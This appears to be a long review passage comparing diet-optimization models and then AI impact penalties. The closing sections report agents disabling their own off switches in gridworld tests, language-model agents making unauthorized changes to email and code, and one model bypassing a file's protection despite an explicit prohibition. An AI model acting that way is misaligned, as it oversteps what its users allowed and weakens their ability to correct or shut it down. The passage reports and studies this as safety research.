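All four common formulas calculate a separate distance for each food and add the results, so the penalty for changing one food doesn't depend on what happens to any other. Suppose someone has cereal with milk for breakfast and rice with beans for dinner. With linear relative distance, halving the cereal and the milk adds 1 to the total, and so does halving the cereal and the beans. But the first change just makes breakfast smaller, while the second leaves too much milk for the cereal and too much rice for the beans.

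Daily totals also omit when people eat each food. A boiled egg may be welcome at breakfast but not as a dessert, and the model counts it the same either way. The totals don't show how much work a food takes to prepare, either. Replacing canned beans with dried ones barely changes the totals but adds an hour or more of cooking. In the Swedish trial, plate waste and the amount eaten varied widely from day to day, so pupils evidently liked some dishes much more than others. The model calculated a single distance for the whole four-week list, which could not predict the days when pupils would eat less or waste more.

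People also differ in taste, which an average distance doesn't capture. Replacing half the beef in a diet with lentils counts as the same distance for someone who loves lentils as for someone who can't stand them. A modeller could give each person different weights, but would first need to find out what they are.

In *Using diet optimization and machine learning*, Van Wonderen, Gerdessen and colleagues (2025) at Wageningen University tried to account for which foods go together. They applied recipe completion, a technique that suggests an ingredient to complete a partial recipe, to meals recorded in a US national survey, and designed menus for vegetarian women of reproductive age.

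Their program learns a number μᵢⱼ for every pair of foods i and j. The number is positive if people often eat the two together and negative if they rarely do. A possible substitute i then receives a score for a particular meal:

score of food i = sum of μᵢⱼ over every food j that remains in the meal

For example, suppose the program has to replace the butter in a breakfast of toast, jam and butter. If peanut butter scores 0.3 with toast and 0.4 with jam, its total is 0.7. If hummus scores 0.4 with toast but −0.5 with jam, its total is −0.1. Both might be reasonable replacements for butter on toast alone, but the jam rules out the hummus. The researchers also multiplied negative scores by an additional factor, so that a bad pairing would count more heavily. To test the program, they took meals that hadn't been used to build it, removed a random food from each, and checked how highly the program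 ranked the missing food among the possible additions.

They then combined the scores with a diet model:

maximize (1 − w) × (lowest substitution score) − w × (largest deviations from nutritional guidelines)

The weight w sets how much nutrition matters relative to acceptability. Using the lowest score prevents several good substitutions from making up for a terrible one. A sum of distances allows this, so a diet can be close to the current one overall and still contain 5.8 liters of water.

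The traditional method chose popular substitutes from the same food group. Recipe completion produced either more nutritious diets or more acceptable substitutes than the traditional method, depending on how many food groups the traditional method used. Van Wonderen and colleagues call recipe completion promising but say its substitutions need more work.

Recipe completion improves on treating foods separately, but it still infers what people would accept from what they already eat. It gives a low score to a good combination that few people have tried. The scores also come from many people's meals, so they don't measure whether a particular person would enjoy the result. Van Wonderen and colleagues describe an earlier project that trained a program to predict the acceptability of whole food baskets, but the training used simulated acceptability scores.

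### Inferring preferences from recorded choices

Another approach, inverse optimization, infers people's preferences from their recorded diets. An ordinary diet model calculates the best diet from a given objective and constraints, whereas inverse optimization looks for an objective or constraints that would make the recorded diet the best choice. If this worked well, a modeller could learn what a person values and then find the healthy diet that person would like most.

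The difficulty is that many different preferences can lead to the same choice. Suppose someone eats at most four portions of bread and beans a day and can get at most three portions of beans. Let p be the value of a portion of bread to this person and q the value of a portion of beans, so that b portions of bread and n of beans are worth

p × b + q × n

If the person chooses one portion of bread and three of beans, the value of bread can't be negative, and beans must be worth at least as much as bread. But the person would make the same choice whether beans were worth slightly more than bread or ten times as much, so watching them make it for a hundred days wouldn't narrow this down. To learn more, the modeller would have to see what the person does when conditions change, for example when beans become expensive.

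Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove this in general for linear problems with a single best solution. A range of objectives leads to that solution, and repeated observations of the same decision can't shrink it. In their simulations, going from ten observations to 10,000 did not bring their method's estimate of the objective any closer to the true one, although it did identify the decision much more accurately. This matters for diets because following a recommendation means making new trade-offs, and people's old choices may reveal very little about those.

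Kimia Ghobadi, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, has worked on several versions of the idea. In *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (2020), Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh inferred hidden limits instead of preferences. A person who is mostly vegetarian, for example, may have an unstated limit on meat. The researchers took 100 daily records covering 26 foods and looked for 30 additional constraints that would permit every recorded day. They then designed diets to maximize protein and diets to minimize sodium, each with and without these constraints.

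Without the inferred limits, the high-protein diet included more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage, and the low-sodium diet consisted of three foods, mostly fruit. With the limits, both diets had more variety and smaller quantities. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh describe the new diets as more palatable, but they measured distance from the recorded days rather than palatability. The average distance, calculated by adding up the differences in servings, fell from 30.5 to 15.2 for the high-protein diet and from 19.0 to 14.5 for the low-sodium one.

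The method makes a result like this very likely, since it draws the limits around the recorded days and allows no diet better than the best of them. The model therefore can't recommend less sodium under the inferred limits than the person consumed on the lowest-sodium day on record. The records also probably don't describe one person's habits, because they are based on a national survey that collects at most two days of food intake from each participant.

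Other versions put more weight on preferences. *Inverse Learning* (2020) infers them from a patient's recorded choices of dishes and uses them to recommend a diet that also meets medical guidelines. *You Are What You Eat* (Ahmadi, Dai and Ghobadi, 2022) sorts people into groups and infers each group's preferences separately, since one person may care most about taste and another about calories. It compares its method with others on how well they group people and how closely the recommended diets follow dietary guidelines. These are reasonable tests of the algorithm, but they don't measure whether people would eat the recommended food.

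Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) applied the method to survey records from 243 American women aged 51 to 75 who had high blood pressure and either diabetes or prediabetes. The recommended diets had to meet the nutritional goals of DASH, a diet for lowering blood pressure. No woman's average recorded diet met these goals, so there was no permitted choice from which to infer a preference. In that case the method goes back to minimizing distance and finds the permitted diet nearest to the recorded one, using squared differences in servings.

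Even the nearest diet often differed greatly from what a woman ate. It removed a median of 53 percent of her recorded servings and added a median of 7.8 servings, mostly from food groups she hadn't recorded eating. On average it added more than a serving of fish a day and almost a serving of legumes. For at least 95 percent of the women, it eliminated eleven food groups that some of them ate, including sweets, fats and oils, and sausages. Evidence from pregnant women in France suggests that introducing new kinds of food is the change people are least willing to make.

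The recommendation also depended on which day the survey recorded. For the 217 women with two days of records, the researchers calculated a separate diet from each day. The same set of nutritional limits was binding in both diets for only 14 percent of these women. Ahmadi and colleagues say their results don't show that people would follow the recommendations.

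## What does closeness cost when the current diet is a bad starting point?

Researchers usually design a new diet because the current one is unhealthy, expensive or polluting, but then use a model that keeps the new diet as close as possible to it. The more of the current diet the model keeps, the less it can fix these problems. Several studies give a rough idea of how much improvement is lost.

### The cost in money

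In 1976, Locks estimated that the cheapest adequate diet cost $0.52 a day and a palatable one $1.15. Victor Smith had already named this kind of difference the "Stigler gap". In the palatable diet, 56 of the 68 foods were at their upper limits, so much of the extra 63 cents came from switching to a more expensive food each time a cheaper one reached its limit. Locks warned that the gap depends on local prices and the modeller's constraints, so it is hard to generalize. His limits also came largely from dietitians' judgment rather than records of what people ate, so he measured the cost of a pleasant diet more than that of a familiar one.

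*Are the lowest-cost healthful food plans culturally and socially acceptable?* (Maillot, Darmon and Drewnowski, 2010) came closer to measuring familiarity. It used a model to find the cheapest diets for French adults from a list of 614 foods, under seven increasingly strict sets of limits. The first set left food choice unrestricted. The next three kept food groups, then subgroups, then smaller families of foods between the 5th and 95th percentiles of what people ate. The fifth capped each food, and the last two removed foods that fewer than 2.5 percent and then 5 percent of people ate, which took out about two-thirds of the list.

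A diet that met every nutritional recommendation cost as little as €1.50 a day when the limits were absent or applied only to broad groups. For women, the cheapest version included porridge, semolina, chicken livers, herring and radishes. Under the strictest limits, the cost was €3.20 for women and €3.40 for men, and the women's diet included salmon, yogurt, walnuts, chocolate and cassoulet. Both versions met the same nutritional requirements, so the increase of €1.70 or more was due only to keeping the diet close to what other French people eat.

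*Assessing the Cost of Nutritionally Adequate and Low-Climate Impact Diets in Finland* offers the most direct comparison. It minimized cost in one model and change from the current diet in another, with the same nutritional requirements. The cheapest adequate diet for an average man cost €1.88 a day, 73 percent less than the €6.90 his current diet cost. It used only 12 of the 74 foods in the model, mostly wheat, rye, potatoes and milk, and had no fruit. The least-change diet cost about €6.00, so staying close to current habits gave up more than four-fifths of the possible saving. It also gave up most of the climate benefit, since the cheapest diet happened to cut emissions by 73 percent and the least-change diet cut them by 27 percent.

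Still, the least-change diets cost no more than what Finns already ate. For women they were 2 percent cheaper than the current diet, and 27 percent cheaper when the model also had to halve emissions, mainly because grains and potatoes replaced meat and dairy. The researchers conclude that culture, rather than affordability, is the main obstacle to such diets in Finland. This is plausible, but they priced only ingredients and not the time spent cooking, which may be longer for a diet with more grains and potatoes and fewer convenience foods.

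### The cost of cutting emissions

In *How low can dietary greenhouse gas emissions be reduced*, Perignon, Masset and colleagues (2016) cut the emissions of the average French diet in steps of 10 percent and measured how much the diet had to change at each step. Meeting the nutritional recommendations alone required changing the amounts of individual foods by about 30 percent. Also cutting emissions by up to 30 percent required very little further change. For example, the model replaced about half the cheese with milk and replaced beef and processed meat with fish.

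Once the cut exceeded 30 percent, the required change in diet rose quickly. Beyond 40 percent, beef and lamb disappeared and starchy foods made up more of the diet. No diet met all the recommendations once the cut exceeded about 70 percent for women or 74 percent for men. So the first part of the reduction required little additional change, at least by this measure, because the diet already had to change to meet nutritional needs.

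The Danish and Norwegian studies, by Nordman et al. and Lengle et al., are more closely comparable because both used the same squared relative distance and the same departure score, the average percentage change per food group.

| Constraints | Change in emissions | Departure score |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark: nutrients only | −10% | 17% |
| Denmark: nutrients and healthy amounts of certain foods | −14% | 27% |
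| Denmark: emissions only | −31% | 16% |
| Denmark: all of these | −31% | 38% |
| Norway: nutrients and healthy amounts of certain foods | −9% | 57% |
| Norway: the same, with the tightest feasible emissions limit | −30% | 81% |
| Norway: the same, keeping current beef and lamb | −15% | 120% |
| Norway: the same, with at least 40 g of legumes | −35% | 156% |

In both countries, much of the change is needed for health. Going by the scores, Norwegians would have to make more than two-thirds of the changes in the 30 percent diet just to follow the nutritional guidelines.

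The Norwegian results also show that protecting one valued food can move the diet as a whole further from what people currently eat. Keeping beef and lamb at current levels raised the departure score from 81 to 120 percent, even though emissions fell only half as much. To make room, the model cut pork from 60 grams to 11 and white meat from 38 grams to 4. Most people who like beef presumably like chicken too, so they might not accept these cuts.

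Legumes inflate the score of 156 percent, as they did for the Danish plant-rich diet. If they count as one of the 53 food groups, their increase from about 4 to 72 grams a day adds about 32 percentage points.

### Why the national figures differ

*Within-food-group optimization improves nutritional adequacy, sustainability, and acceptability of modeled diets* (2025) collects results from several countries on how much food quantities change when emissions are cut by about 30 percent. The change is 30 percent in a later Danish paper, between 40 and 65 percent in a group of European countries, and up to 69 percent in France. These figures alone don't show that the French have to change their diets more than twice as much as the Danes.

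However, estimates for France alone cover nearly the whole range. Perignon and colleagues found about 30 percent, Florent Vieux and colleagues estimated an average of 45 percent for France and Finland, and the 69 percent comes from the study that introduced INDIGOO. Countries differ in what people eat and how much pollution their farms produce, but differences between models seem to matter at least as much.

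One such difference is whether the model starts from an average diet or from individual diets. INDIGOO designed a diet for each person, while Perignon and colleagues started from the average diet. Suppose half the population eats 400 grams of fruit a day, the other half eats none, and the target is 200 grams. The average diet already meets the target, so a population model adds no fruit, while an individual model has to add 200 grams a day for the people who eat none. Averages therefore tend to understate the change required of the people who have to make it.

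The constraints differ too. Denmark and Norway have broadly similar food, yet the Norwegian diet had about twice the departure score for almost the same cut. The Norwegian model removed alcohol completely and limited sodium, which was one of its hardest requirements to meet. The Danish model allowed some alcohol and didn't limit sodium. Nordman and colleagues also set iron at 11.4 milligrams a day, the average requirement of women before menopause. When they raised it to 16 milligrams, enough for most of these women, the departure score rose from 38 to 73 percent, so a single nutrient requirement can matter as much as the choice of country.

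How finely a model divides foods also affects how much the diet has to change. Some models in the 2025 comparison had 11 food groups and others had 402. The study tested this on US data by first changing only the total amount of each food group, so that more bread meant more of every kind of bread in the same proportions. Cutting emissions by 30 percent and meeting the nutritional guidelines then required a change of 44 percent on average, with a range of 36 to 58 percent depending on how the researchers grouped the foods. When the model could also change the mix within each group, for example by replacing a beef burger with a turkey burger or ordinary white bread with a bread richer in iron, the average fell to 23 percent.

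Some reduction was certain, because giving a model more options can never increase the smallest change required, but the size of the reduction is still useful to know. These diets may not be easier to accept, since even swaps between similar foods were unpopular in the survey by Bianchi and colleagues. Advice about particular breads and burgers is also harder to remember than advice about food groups, as noted in the study.

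### Objections to the baseline

All these figures measure distance from a diet that people recorded in the past. The dietary data in the studies that Baungaard and colleagues reviewed were on average eight years old at publication. Some dietary data are much older. The later German model by Schäfer and colleagues uses a survey from 2005 to 2007, which was still the most recent national one.

The Norwegian model used a survey from 2010 and 2011. A newer survey, which came too late for Lengle and colleagues to use, found that by 2022 and 2023 Norwegians were eating less wholegrain bread, fruit and lean fish, and more cheese. The model had already cut cheese from 43 grams a day to about 5, so the real change would be larger than the published one. Using the newer survey would make the baseline more accurate but also move it further from a healthy diet.

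A more serious objection is that the model treats a low intake as a preference when it can reflect poverty or poor local supply. Babb and colleagues cite earlier work by Babb arguing that the formula behind US food benefits made existing consumption look normal and hid the barriers poor people face in getting food. In the worst case, a government could give people too little money for fruit, see that they don't buy fruit, and then design a diet with little fruit for them.

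Nutritionists often recommend lentils, powdered milk and organ meats to poor families as part of a cheap, healthy diet, and some commentators blame the families for not eating them. Maillot and colleagues point out that most other people don't eat much of these foods either. They quote Adam Smith, who counted among the necessities of life "whatever the custom of the country renders it indecent for creditable people" to go without. On this view, a food budget should allow poor people to eat roughly as others do.

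Modellers can accept these arguments and still keep diets close to existing practice, but the arguments suggest using what the general population eats as the reference, as Verly-Jr and colleagues did when they set bounds for poor households in Brazil. This can make diets more expensive. The French limits reflected the habits of the whole adult population, and the strictest of them more than doubled the cost of a nutritious diet.

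Baungaard and colleagues point out that models also treat foods missing from current diets as unacceptable, whatever their potential. This affects legumes most, which few people eat yet although they are cheap, nutritious and low in emissions. In the Norwegian diet with 30 percent lower emissions, legumes rose only from 4 grams a day to 7, and in the Danish diet they stayed at one gram.

The distance formula can discourage such a food but can't forbid it. When Lengle and colleagues required the model to keep current beef and lamb, other sources of nutrients became scarce, and legumes rose to 28 grams even though the model set no minimum for them. An upper bound based on current intake is stricter because the model can't exceed it.

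### Ways to repair it

One remedy is to require a minimum amount of the neglected food, like the minimum for nuts in Denmark. In Lengle and colleagues' Norwegian study, a minimum of 40 grams of legumes raised the departure score from 57 to 67 percent when there was no limit on emissions, and barely changed emissions, which fell by 8 percent instead of 9. The minimum helped more when the emissions limit was tightened, because diets with it could cut emissions by 35 percent, compared with 30 percent for those without it.

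That last result is odd because the legume diets had to satisfy the original constraints and several extra ones, and adding constraints can only rule diets out. A diet that reached 35 percent under the stricter rules should also have been available under the original ones. The legume scenario presumably had a looser constraint somewhere, most likely a higher upper limit on legumes. If so, the improvement came from allowing more legumes rather than from requiring a minimum amount.

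This is a reason to use wider bounds, at least for foods that people would benefit from eating more often. According to Maillot and colleagues, the upper bounds in the 2006 US Thrifty Food Plan were generally three to ten times average consumption, partly because Americans ate almost no whole grains while the guidelines recommended that half of all grains be whole. But wide bounds on every food would bring back the original problem of strange diets, so it makes more sense to widen them selectively.

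Another option is to start from the diets of people who already eat well. The 2021 US plan did this, but Zhao and colleagues found that its cost and food group limits left the baseline with little influence. The approach should work better where budgets are less restrictive, since the baseline would contain more vegetables and legumes that people already eat. But healthy eaters tend to be richer, so a modeller may end up replacing the habits of poor people with those of people who can afford more expensive food.

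Finally, the diet can change in stages. The Norwegian Environment Agency favors a gradual reduction in red meat, and a model could do something similar by treating each new diet as the baseline for the next. Smaller steps greatly reduce the total squared relative distance. In the Danish example, raising legumes from 1 gram to 40 in one step added 1,521 to the distance. Doubling them five times, to 32 grams, and then adding the last 8 grams contributes only about 5 in total.

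People would end up eating the same 40 grams, so the saving is real only if they get used to each stage before the next begins. A careful modeller would check this with a new survey. Norway's last two surveys were twelve years apart. At that rate, the sixth stage would start sixty years after the first. The modeller could instead assume that everyone had followed the earlier stages, but then the baseline would no longer be what people eat.

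### Starting from the goal instead

In 2019 the EAT-Lancet Commission, an international group of scientists, set targets for human health and limits on the environmental damage from food, then proposed a reference diet for the whole world that would satisfy both. The diet is mostly plants, with about 75 grams of legumes, 50 grams of nuts and only 14 grams of red meat a day. It doesn't start from what people currently eat, but each food has a range around its target so that countries can adapt the diet to their own cooking afterwards.

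The plant-rich diet behind Denmark's official guidelines is such an adaptation. The least-change diet by Nordman and colleagues has the same emissions, so the two show what each method asks of people:

| Grams per day | Current diet | Least-change diet | Plant-rich diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef and lamb | 51 | 5 | 9 |
| Pork | 88 | 58 | 10 |
| Legumes (dry) | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Nuts and seeds | 6 | 20 | 38 |
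| Cheese | 45 | 12 | 20 |
| Wheat bread | 86 | 160 | 97 |
| Soft drinks | 190 | 19 | 54 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 241 | 24 | 75 |

The least-change diet keeps most of the pork but cuts cheese, soft drinks and alcohol more than the plant-rich diet does. A Dane who enjoys beer and cheese could reasonably prefer the plant-rich diet, despite its much higher departure score. Starting from the goal instead of the current diet therefore doesn't always produce the diet that feels more foreign.

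It does make it easier to overlook what people can afford. Critics of the 2019 EAT-Lancet report said it concentrated on health and the environment and neglected cost, and a later analysis by other researchers found that many of the world's poor could not afford the diet. The commission's 2025 update kept the mostly plant-based diet and added justice to its aims, including fair access to healthy food. According to Baungaard and colleagues, the commission has also called for adapting the diet to different cultures.

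Denmark built its guidelines on the diet, but Italy's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva objected in 2019 that it threatened traditional diets and farming jobs. The World Health Organization then withdrew its sponsorship of a launch event in Geneva. Norway's meat and dairy industry, which accounts for 74 percent of the country's agricultural employment, has rejected Nordic and international sustainability guidelines as unsuited to the country. Lengle and colleagues also cite the world's largest opinion survey on climate change, in which a shift towards plant-based food was by far the least popular measure.

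This opposition is to eating less meat in general, so a least-change diet would probably face much of it too. To cut emissions by 30 percent, the Norwegian model reduced beef and lamb from 62 grams a day to 13. Cattle farmers have little reason to care that the diet is otherwise as close as possible to what Norwegians eat now.

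## How do AI impact penalties work?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to maximize a score its designers defined. The designers can't list everything people care about, just as Dantzig didn't think to limit salt. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score for changing its surroundings more than its task requires, in the hope that it will leave alone whatever the designers forgot to mention. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe these penalties as dealing with the second half of the instruction to do a task and "do nothing else".

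### What happens to things the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem mathematically. In the model, people value several attributes of the world. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

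If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This isn't always a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm can become arbitrarily large under two conditions:

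- For any level of value, the possible states that reach it form a bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot could maximize some incomplete proxy while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

As a small example, suppose people value two things, in amounts x and y. Their total value is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the last. Resources limit x + y to 10, the world starts at (3, 3), and the proxy is x alone.

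| State (x, y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the start | 3 | 2.20 |
| (7, 3) | 7 | 3.04 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| (5, 5), the true best | 5 | 3.22 |

The robot can first use spare resources to raise x to 7, which increases the world's value. After that, every unit it adds to x comes out of y. At (9, 1) that value is back to its starting level, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero. The proxy rises the whole time, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

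Changing either condition changes the result. If y couldn't fall below 2, the robot would stop at (8, 2), where the value is 2.77, still better than the start. If the value were x + y instead, trading y for x would do no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimizes this proxy, total value rises briefly and then falls below where it began. The same happens when the proxy is any other pair of the four attributes.

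One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a real gain. In the small case, the robot then stops at (7, 3) with a value of 3.04, which achieves about 83 percent of the possible improvement. It can't reach the true optimum because that would require raising y, which it must hold constant.

The designer could also update the proxy. At (7, 3) an extra unit of y is worth more than an extra unit of x, so the designer could tell the robot to pursue y and stop it at (5, 5). This works only if the designer knows what people currently need most and checks often enough.

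Holding the omitted attributes constant is also difficult, because the robot would need to identify them. Impact penalties are meant to avoid this problem by measuring change in the world as a whole.

### Three ways to measure impact

The usual form is

total reward = task reward − β × distance between the current state and a baseline state

which resembles the penalty version of a diet model. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate it with a vase and an omelette. With a suitable weight β, an agent walks around a vase in its path, since the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette.

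An early proposal came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They were worried about very powerful AI, for which even a goal like filtering spam could be dangerous, since shutting down the internet would achieve it. Their objective is

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, which has an upper limit so that no task can justify an enormous impact, R is the impact and μ is its weight. The baseline is a world where nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To measure R, they would describe the world with millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of values for these variables, then

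R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

An AI could hardly take over the world without shifting some of these probabilities. The formula uses probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could predict. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter whose vote then decides a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count that as a high impact. They developed the proposal through thought experiments, including one about an asteroid, and did not build a test environment.

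Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, did test their penalties, using gridworlds. These are tiny simulated worlds, like very simple video games, in which an agent moves one square at a time. Their measure, relative reachability, depends on what the agent could still bring about. In a world without chance events, the reachability of state s from state z is

R(z; s) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from z to s, and γ is 1 or slightly less. If the agent can't get there at all, R is zero. The distance is then

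d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

With γ = 1, an action that cuts off a tenth of the states reachable from the baseline adds a tenth as much distance as one that cuts off all of them.

In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, didn't distinguish between the two because neither push can be fully undone. After a sideways push, the agent can return the box but ends up on the other side of it. The agent therefore took the shortest path. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more because it made many more states unreachable, and the agent took the longer path.

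Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward the agent could collect for goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

penalty = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

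scale = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

For example, suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If an action changes these to 6 and 12, the penalty is 4 + 2 = 6 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the agent's reward falls by 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2.

Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues tested agents in a gridworld where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, much like the box. Five random goals were enough to keep the agents from doing so. An action that makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve probably does the same to the goal the designers should have specified, so the agent can protect that goal without knowing what it is.

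The formula also penalizes gains in ability because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. When Krakovna and colleagues tested agents whose baseline was doing nothing, those penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and those penalized for any change left it alone. This held for both relative reachability and attainable utility. But penalizing any change also discourages improvements.

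*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the more basic objection that attainable utility protects the agent's own options rather than other people's. Protecting the agent's options often protects other people's too, since nobody can use a broken vase. But deleting a stranger's only copy of a photograph might barely affect what the agent can do later.

### Choosing the baseline

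The baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure of distance. Researchers compared three:

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when it began | blocks changes made by others |
| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | undoes its own good effects |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped only its latest action | ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

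Krakovna and colleagues showed the first fault with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person who eats it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and interfering with the dish doesn't save any time. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so when relative reachability or attainable utility was measured from the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, the agent took the dish off the belt.

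The inaction baseline fixes this, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails in another test, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, the rescued vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

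A badly designed impact penalty can be worse than none. In both tests, agents with the wrong baseline scored 0 on a scale where 0 is the bad behavior and 1 is ideal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase.

Stepwise inaction avoids both faults. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue later. But on its own it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes a vase on the belt. Catching such effects requires predicting what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, and comparing the predictions with and without the latest action.

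The size of the penalty can depend heavily on how far ahead the comparison looks. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The penalty for disabling the off switch is 1 if the comparison looks one step ahead, but 250 at their usual settings if it looks far enough ahead to include the shutdown that the action prevents. Their simplest agent looked only one step ahead and failed the off-switch test.

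Even with predictions, stepwise inaction depends on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road with coffee inside. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then the designer has to define a sensible default for each task.

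The test results also make the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score that accounted for side effects. A designer working on a real problem has no such score, and one who did could just give it to the agent as its objective.

### What the world already shows about preferences

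Leaving things alone can be expected to be usually safe, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), proposing that an agent can learn what people want from the state their surroundings are already in.

Suppose a robot arrives in a house where Alice has lived for a while and sees an unbroken vase in a narrow hallway. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. Say the vase had a 10 percent chance of surviving if she didn't care and a 90 percent chance if she did, and the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to care or not. After seeing the vase intact, it should put the probability that she cares at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. *Reward-rational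 (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example of a carpet with no footprints, which suggests that people have been walking around it on purpose.

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, a method by Shah and colleagues, applies this reasoning to whole histories. It accounts for the ways people could have behaved before the robot arrived and searches for preferences that would make the present state likely. This can reveal what people want done as well as what they want avoided. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked, whereas an impact penalty would only discourage the robot from disturbing the basket.

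Considering every possible past is feasible only in gridworlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced this search with neural networks that work backwards from the present. In a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a movement skill after seeing a single state from a robot that already had it. This is a good demonstration, but a simulated robot that performs a skill perfectly leaves much clearer evidence than a household does. Some of what is in a house is there because nobody had the time or money to change it.

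### From gridworlds to language models

Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2021, and few people have used them outside small simulations. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues said was intractable beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments, mainly because an agent has to observe the state of the world to calculate them.

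*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts attainable utility by calculating it from an agent's beliefs about the world, so that the agent doesn't need to observe everything. Low impact is one of five objectives in strict order of priority, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task itself. Nayebi proves that in a simplified one-step game the best assistant always waits for a human before acting. Designers still have to train a real system to measure each objective accurately. POLAR, a more practical descendant of reachability, is a guard that blocks an agent's actions if they are hard to reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions it in a survey of such tools.

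The problem has become much less hypothetical because people now give language models access to their email, calendars and code. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but there are two such emails. An agent that guesses may look helpful while sending the wrong one.

The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of runs counted as successful. Ambiguous requests raised the second figure, because the right response to them was to ask a question and any change counted as a violation. On clear requests, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models completed most of their tasks.

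Coding agents have similar problems. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents created unrequested files in up to 79 percent of runs on system tasks, though stray test scripts are a fairly mild side effect. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a test of whether agents exceed their authority on harmless tasks. According to a summary in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so at a rate of 17.1 percent without that statement. The agent evidently relied on the written limits and was worse at inferring the unwritten ones, which impact penalties are meant to cover.

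Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, looked for such behavior in more natural conditions by cutting off real coding sessions and continuing them from that point. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is the least concerning, three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1. Serious overreach was therefore uncommon, but it was not always easy to prevent. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited bypassing a file's protection, two of the models stopped doing it, but Kimi K3 did not.

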